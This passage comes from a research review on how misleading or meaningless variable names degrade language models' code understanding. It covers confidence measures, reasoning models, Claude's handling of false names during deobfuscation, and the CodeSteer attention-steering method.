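confidence = average log-probability of the tokens in the response

They called a wrong answer highly confident if this value was at least one standard deviation above the model's average under the same conditions.

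Misleading names did not generally make wrong answers more confident. Compared with plain renaming, confidence in wrong answers fell for 26 of the 50 functions and rose for 24. Highly confident errors were most common where the new names were especially far in meaning from the old ones and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on names. In that group, 8 of 80 answers (10%) were confidently wrong, compared with 5% where both measures were low. With so few answers in the group, the difference could be chance.

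The measure also describes the wording of a whole response, which may have little to do with the model's confidence in its final answer. Accuracy fell sharply at the highest confidence levels, probably because some models had started repeating themselves, and repeated text is very predictable.

### Does written reasoning remove the problem?

R1-Distill and SmolLM3 were the models that misleading names hurt most, and both were trained to reason in writing. Their averages include many prompts that discouraged careful reasoning, however, so a fairer test uses only the prompt with line-by-line simulation and a solved example. These are the numbers of functions, out of 20, that each model got right with it:

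| Model | Original | Plain renaming | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 13 | 14 | 9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 11 | 11 | 5 |

Twenty functions is a very small sample, but as in the full results, misleading names did harm and meaningless names did not.

Spiess and colleagues compared a model with its reasoning version on a larger scale. On Python functions from CRUXEval, replacing all names with common but irrelevant ones lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 37.9% to 34.6%. A version of the same model that DeepSeek had trained to reason fell from 66.1% to 61.3%. Reasoning made the model far more accurate but did not reduce the loss from renaming. R1-Distill lost only 1.1 points in this test, compared with the 12.0 above. The two results are more consistent than they seem, because CRUXEval is in Python, where misleading names had lowered R1-Distill's accuracy by only about 5 points.

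The models also showed no sign of extra checking when names were misleading. On the larger set of functions, correct responses averaged 962 tokens of reasoning with misleading names and 925 with meaningless ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

DeepSeek-R1 did well on programs that swapped the meanings of Python functions, but the swap was explicit in the first line of those programs. Nothing flags a misleading variable name, so a model has to detect the conflict unaided. R1 is also far larger than R1-Distill, which may explain some of the contrast.

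### Correct comments beside wrong names

A model may repeat a false name even when it understands the code. Guzmán Lorenzo examined this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with two JavaScript programs. One simulates a network whose points push each other apart, and the other finds the shortest route across a grid. In the simulation, `repulsion` became `attraction`, and `damping`, which slows movement, became `amplification`. An obfuscation tool then scrambled the code and encoded the names in a separate table.

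When asked to deobfuscate the programs, Claude decoded the false names and used them in all 13 baseline runs. But it usually understood what the misnamed operation did, since its comments or explanations described the operation correctly in 15 of the 17 simulation runs checked for this. For example, it wrote the comment "Repulsion force strength" next to a setting called `attraction`.

Guzmán Lorenzo did the scoring alone and knew which names were false. A correct comment could also come from recognising a familiar kind of simulation rather than tracing the arithmetic, since programs that lay out networks nearly always use repulsion. But Claude was able to trace the arithmetic in readable versions of the code, where it had noticed reversed names by following the mathematical signs.

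Telling Claude to verify the names did not help. `attraction` remained in all nine runs across three such prompts, including one that warned of deliberately false names. Asking Claude to write a fresh implementation worked much better. The name `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none, while the correct names appeared in all five. Claude could therefore choose the right names when the task allowed it.

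Claude may have treated deobfuscation like translation, with the decoded names as part of the original text. That is reasonable, because someone recovering a program usually wants its original names, and other code may refer to them. Claude even kept names unrelated to the subject, such as `invoice` for a method that estimates distance. But when all the names came from engineering, Claude replaced them in all five runs.

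The false names can still mislead anyone who reads the restored code. In a small trial, a fresh copy of Claude received restored code with wrong names and correct comments, and was asked to verify the names. It flagged the wrong names in two of three runs but did not fully correct the code in any of them.

### Steering attention towards the computation

If a model gives names too much weight, one remedy is to direct more of its attention to the statements that determine the answer. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, do this without any retraining. Their method, CodeSteer, has three steps:

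1. Build a graph of the program's data flow, conditions and calls.
2. Find the parts that depend on the input and also influence the output, and add the conditions that govern them.
3. While the model writes its answer, shift attention towards the tokens in those parts.

Leaving out a small constant, the shift multiplies each token's attention by its relevance, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

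new attention ∝ old attention × relevance^β

A larger β makes the shift stronger. Suppose an irrelevant token has attention 0.6 and relevance 0.1, and a relevant one has attention 0.4 and relevance 0.9. With β = 1, multiplying attention by relevance gives 0.06 and 0.36, so the relevant token's share of attention rises from 40% to 86%. CodeSteer changes only about a quarter of the attention heads in some of the later layers.

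The models had to say whether statements about a Java program's output were true or false. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Programs | Change to the code | Original | Obfuscated | Obfuscated, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | Renaming | 76.5% | 40.2% | 78.3% |
| HumanEval-X | Flattening | 76.5% | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| CruxEval-X | Renaming | 83.1% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| CruxEval-X | Flattening | 83.1% | 67.8% | 76.1% |

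The recovery after renaming is striking, but some of it may come from getting the model to give an answer at all. A score of 40.2% on true-or-false questions is oddly low, since guessing would give about 50% if the two answers were equally common. Responses with no usable answer counted as wrong, and they were much more common among the errors.

Three of the four steered scores are also close to or higher than the scores on the original programs, which suggests that steering helps in general as well as undoing the damage from obfuscation. Rong and colleagues did not report results for steering on the original programs, which would show how much of the gain is specific to obfuscated code. Steering towards randomly chosen tokens would be another useful control.

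The benefit varied between models and kinds of rewriting. DeepSeek-6.7B recovered only 28% of its loss on CruxEval-X. Steering had no effect when the obfuscation rewrote arithmetic or reversed conditions, because the difficulty then lies within a single expression. The analysis tool could process only 152 of the 820 longer programs, which had 300 to 600 lines.

The renamed programs had meaningless names, so the method remains untested on the misleading names that hurt R1-Distill. Steering might even make the effect of misleading names worse, because the relevant statements also contain variable names. Directing attention to `smoothArea = smoothArea + 1` also directs it to `smoothArea`. A version that gave names less weight than operators could avoid this.

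### Larger and newer models

Larger models often handle meaningless names well. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of ordinary programs into working Python and 90.0% of obfuscated ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B did slightly better on obfuscated programs (90.5%) than on ordinary ones (88.3%). However, translation is an easy test, because a model can often convert code line by line without working out what it is for. The obfuscation also included no misleading names.

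Among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to passing a test that uses real but irrelevant words. Such words hardly affected it in Spiess and colleagues' experiment.

No published study seems to have tested misleading names on the strongest models of late 2026, the Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families. A useful test would ask these models and professional developers to predict the outputs of new functions with false names that each suggest a specific wrong output. The models would be tested with reasoning switched on and off.
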